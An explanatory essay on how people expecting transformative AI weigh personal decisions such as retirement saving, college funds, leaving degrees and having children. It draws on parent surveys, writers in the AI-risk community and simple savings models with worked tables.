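In the best available survey, the Harris Poll questioned 921 American parents of schoolchildren in April 2026 for the finance company Credit Karma. According to WSOC-TV's *How AI is reshaping how parents think about their kids' futures*, 15% had already cut their college savings because they were less certain that college would be worth the cost, and 27% were rethinking how much to save for education. But 34% were saving more overall, to give their children a financial cushion. Some parents may be in both groups, since a family can move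 money from a college account to a general one.

The parents were responding to fears about jobs, and the published results contain nothing about extinction. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of people who work on AI risk, so we don't know what share of them have stopped paying into a pension or put off having a child.

### A normal life as a hedge

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, thinks AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He takes this into account when planning his work but has mostly ignored it in his personal life. He saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead, and is raising his children to live in something like the world of the recent past.

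He reasons that most futures with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad. If everybody ends up rich or dead, it will hardly matter how wisely he saved or brought up his children. His private choices matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger a change than the internet, so he plans for that.

The argument is good, but it leaves out what people give up by saving. If everyone dies in 2032, a couple who skipped an expensive holiday in 2027 to save money will have gained nothing by it. The argument also barely covers intermediate futures, such as one where AI takes most jobs and the gains go to shareholders. Kaufman does allow exceptions. He is a little more willing to put up with sore joints while he waits for better medicine, and warier of investments that tie up his money, including the solar panels he has already bought.

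Zvi Mowshowitz reaches similar conclusions from a much gloomier forecast. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he argues that a normal life is worth living even if disaster is likely, because a normal future might still happen and people who know they haven't prepared for one will feel the strain. He also thinks that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but not for years, and that even the most pessimistic forecasts he has seen leave enough time for people to face the consequences.

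He therefore advises people to save most of what they would have saved otherwise, and to bring forward a few things they have always wanted to do. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage. Someone who plans to repay a loan in 2033 has to start preparing now, so the loan gives them little extra to spend, while someone who doesn't plan to repay will be in serious trouble if 2033 is an ordinary year.

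Mowshowitz says that the RAND Corporation's nuclear planners paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. He cites no source for the story, but if it is true, the planners had to grow old without those savings.

Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, takes short timelines seriously but has decided to carry on as normal. She admits this is a form of denial. But if she really believed the world had two years left, a friend's engagement or a death in the family would mean less to her, and she doesn't want that. She also thinks that feeling they have very little time leads people to make impulsive choices, such as spending money they later wish they had kept.

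### How much to save

A simple model shows how far someone should cut their saving if it might turn out to be useless. Suppose a person has 100 units to divide between now and later, and savings earn no interest. Let *q* be the chance that savings will matter. The person chooses the split that maximises:

ln(spending now) + *q* × ln(spending later)

The logarithm, ln, means that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so an extra unit is worth more to someone who has little. At the best split, moving one more unit from now to later brings no gain, which happens when 1/(spending now) equals *q*/(spending later). The share saved is then *q*/(1 + *q*).

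| Chance that savings will matter (*q*) | Share saved |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 20% | 17% |

Saving falls more slowly than *q*. When *q* is 40%, the person still saves 57% as much as someone who is certain to need the money. One proposed shortcut is to multiply normal savings by the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by retirement. At 40%, the shortcut gives 20 units, compared with 29 in the model. The person who proposed it also found, in rough calculations, that it probably led people to save too little.

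Interest doesn't change these proportions. If savings grow tenfold, later spending is ten times higher under every plan. When benefit is measured as the logarithm of spending, this adds the same amount to each plan, so their ranking stays the same. This weakens the argument that people should save heavily because AI could make stocks a thousand times more valuable. The argument is stronger for someone who plans to give the money away, because the last dollar given may do nearly as much good as the first.

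#### If wages collapse

In the first model, savings are the only source of money later. Most people also expect wages or a state pension, but AI could take those away while capital keeps its value. Companies that can buy AI labour have less need to pay people, so investments may become a person's only income.

Suppose a worker has 100 units now and would earn another 60 later in an ordinary future. If wages collapse, the worker will have only savings to live on. If AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone, savings are useless. The table gives the best amount to save, calculated with the same logarithms.

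| What the worker expects | Best amount to save |
|---|---|
| An ordinary future for certain | 20 |
| 50% ordinary, 50% wage collapse | 41 |
| 60% ordinary, 40% savings useless | 0 |
| 30% ordinary, 30% wage collapse, 40% savings useless | 28 |

In the last two rows, the worker sees the same 40% chance that savings will be useless, but should save nothing in the first case and 28 units in the second, which is more than someone sure of an ordinary future should save. So a person who asks only whether AI will make money pointless can save the wrong amount. They also need to ask how they would live if AI took their job and they still had to pay for rent and goods.

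In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a newly qualified doctor in India expected AI to put even highly skilled professionals out of work by the 2030s, and doubted that India could afford to support them. The doctor planned to save money, emigrate, and become a citizen of a rich country within seven years. The doctor thought a long period of unemployment was less likely than not, but prepared for it because that was the future in which preparation would help.

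In a survey by the pension company TIAA, 51% of Generation Z respondents expected AI to reduce their retirement savings (Fore, 2026, *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most anxious generation*).

The model assumes that savings hold their value in a wage collapse and that governments don't step in. But voters might demand high taxes on capital, a basic income might replace much of the lost pay, or an investor might back the wrong companies. These possibilities lower the best amount to save, but not to zero unless the worker is confident of support from elsewhere.

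### Having children

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has said that AI is the reason he doesn't have a second child. His estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to over 70%, and he later came to expect it even sooner. His reason is mainly about other people's welfare, because he believed another child would substantially interfere with his work to reduce the danger from AI. He thought much depended on whether a parent is doing such work and how much another child would interfere with it.

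In *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurković writes that he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's and now probably won't get to, because he thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. One commenter replied that he could almost certainly raise a family if he tried. The commenter turned out to give superintelligence only about a 1% chance of arriving in those 20 years, so their disagreement was really about AI.

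Another commenter noted that about half of all children once died before age 15. If a 50% chance of dying in childhood were a good reason not to have children, hardly anyone before industrialisation should have had any. The comparison isn't exact, because parents in the past could hope that some of their children would live, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill all of them.

Other people with similar fears have decided to have children. One person in the most pessimistic group of forecasters, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about four years, announced that they were having a child that year. In *Would you have a baby in 2024?*, a mother wrote that she had once thought a child would not be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after her first was born, she felt it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was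 expecting her second in January.

Julia Wise gives the fullest argument for having children in *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She thinks a reasonably happy life that ends early is better than never being born. Most children seem to her to be having a good time by about age one, so even five or ten more years would be very worthwhile for them. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

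She admits that her argument assumes death is the worst outcome, and that she hasn't thought through worse futures. It also compares a short life with no life at all, but many couples are choosing between having a child now and having one later. For them, what they would lose by waiting matters more than whether a short life is worth living.

Wise accepts that someone whose work might influence AI could reasonably put that work ahead of having children, or could decide that having children is a personal choice, whatever its effect on the work. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. But she thinks it would harm a field if people came to see childlessness as a sign of dedication. Mowshowitz advises people to have children, and would reconsider that advice only for the very few people who are uniquely placed to help.

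Wise compares today's parents to people who trained their sons as blacksmiths in 1750. The factories were coming, but they took a long time to replace the old trades, so stopping the training would have been a mistake. She doesn't want to be a crackpot whose children are unprepared for a fairly normal life. Her children go to the local state school, and she tries to be "more grasshopper, less ant", with more hugs and travel, even when travelling means missing lessons.

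The film-maker Daniel Roher learned in 2023 that he was going to be a father, at about the time he began a documentary on AI, and he made the film partly about that (Ostrovsky, 2026, *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?*). Among AI company leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called having children a wonderful idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought there was too much uncertainty to say and advised, "Just do what you were going to do" (Digital Today), but conceded that this was not a satisfying answer.

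### Distress

Two people who expected AI to transform or end their lives separately compared the news to a medical diagnosis. Clymer said it made him want to go home and hug his parents. The other sought counselling after the date they expected such AI moved about 20 years closer within a few months, and antidepressants helped. They kept saving for retirement, but also spent more on everyday life and threw more parties.

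Speaking about jobs, Parv Mahajan, a student who works with Georgia Tech's AI safety group, told the AJC for *AI is on the rise* (2026) that people who understand the problem are "having a really bad time" because it seems hopeless. In the Harris Poll, 69% of parents said AI had made thinking about their child's future career more stressful.

These figures show that worry about work is widespread. Nobody knows how many people are seriously distressed by the thought of extinction, or whether AI safety workers are more anxious than people in other demanding jobs. Distress matters to these decisions because someone who has just had a fright is in a poor state to make an irreversible choice.

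### Being wrong in either direction

| Decision | Loss from acting on an early date if AI comes late | Loss from carrying on as normal if AI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a degree | A later graduation after a leave of absence, or the whole qualification after dropping out | Time to earn money or do useful work |
| Stopping pension contributions | Investment growth, tax relief and any employer's share | The pleasure of spending the money, or quick access to it |
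| Putting off a child | Possibly the chance to have one | Time for urgent work, and perhaps a child's safety |

A student who takes a leave of absence loses much less than one who drops out if AI comes late, and gains nearly as much if it comes early. Clymer took a gap year, which let him try the work before he gave up his place. Dropping out makes sense mainly when the university won't extend the leave or the student is confident they won't need the degree.

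Pension savings are easier to withdraw early than they seem. An American who empties a retirement account early usually pays a 10% penalty as well as income tax, and Mowshowitz says getting the money takes about a week. He adds that it doesn't take very many years for the tax advantages to outweigh the penalty, but the number depends on the saver's returns and tax rates. Suppose income tax stays at 25%, investments grow by 7% a year, and growth in an ordinary account is taxed at 25% each year. The pension is then worth more after about nine years, even with the penalty. With 5% growth taxed at 15%, that takes about 20 years.

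Even so, the saver in the first example who withdraws after five years ends up with only about 6% less than in an ordinary account. If an employer adds 50 cents for every dollar, the pension is worth more than the ordinary account from the first day, provided the worker can keep the employer's share when leaving the job. Wanting money within reach, as Hendrycks does, is therefore a reason to keep some savings outside a pension, but a weak reason to turn down an employer's contribution.

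College savings also keep options open. Shaan Patel, whose company prepares students for entrance tests, told Prior that parents who stop saving remove choices before the child is old enough to make them. Patel has a financial interest in students going to college, but the point is sound. In the Harris Poll, parents who hadn't made all the financial changes they wanted most often said they were waiting until their child was older, to see what AI does to the job market.

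Decisions about children are the hardest to reverse, because people can't undo a birth and those who wait may not be able to have a child later. The list of advice that opens with a trip to Italy tells readers not to rush into parenthood, on the grounds that fertility medicine will make pregnancy in a woman's forties roughly as routine in the 2030s as it is in her thirties today. If a 36-year-old woman waits for this reason and AI progress stalls, she could be 45 with much the same treatments as now. She might then be unable to have a child, even though she would have had decades to spend with one.
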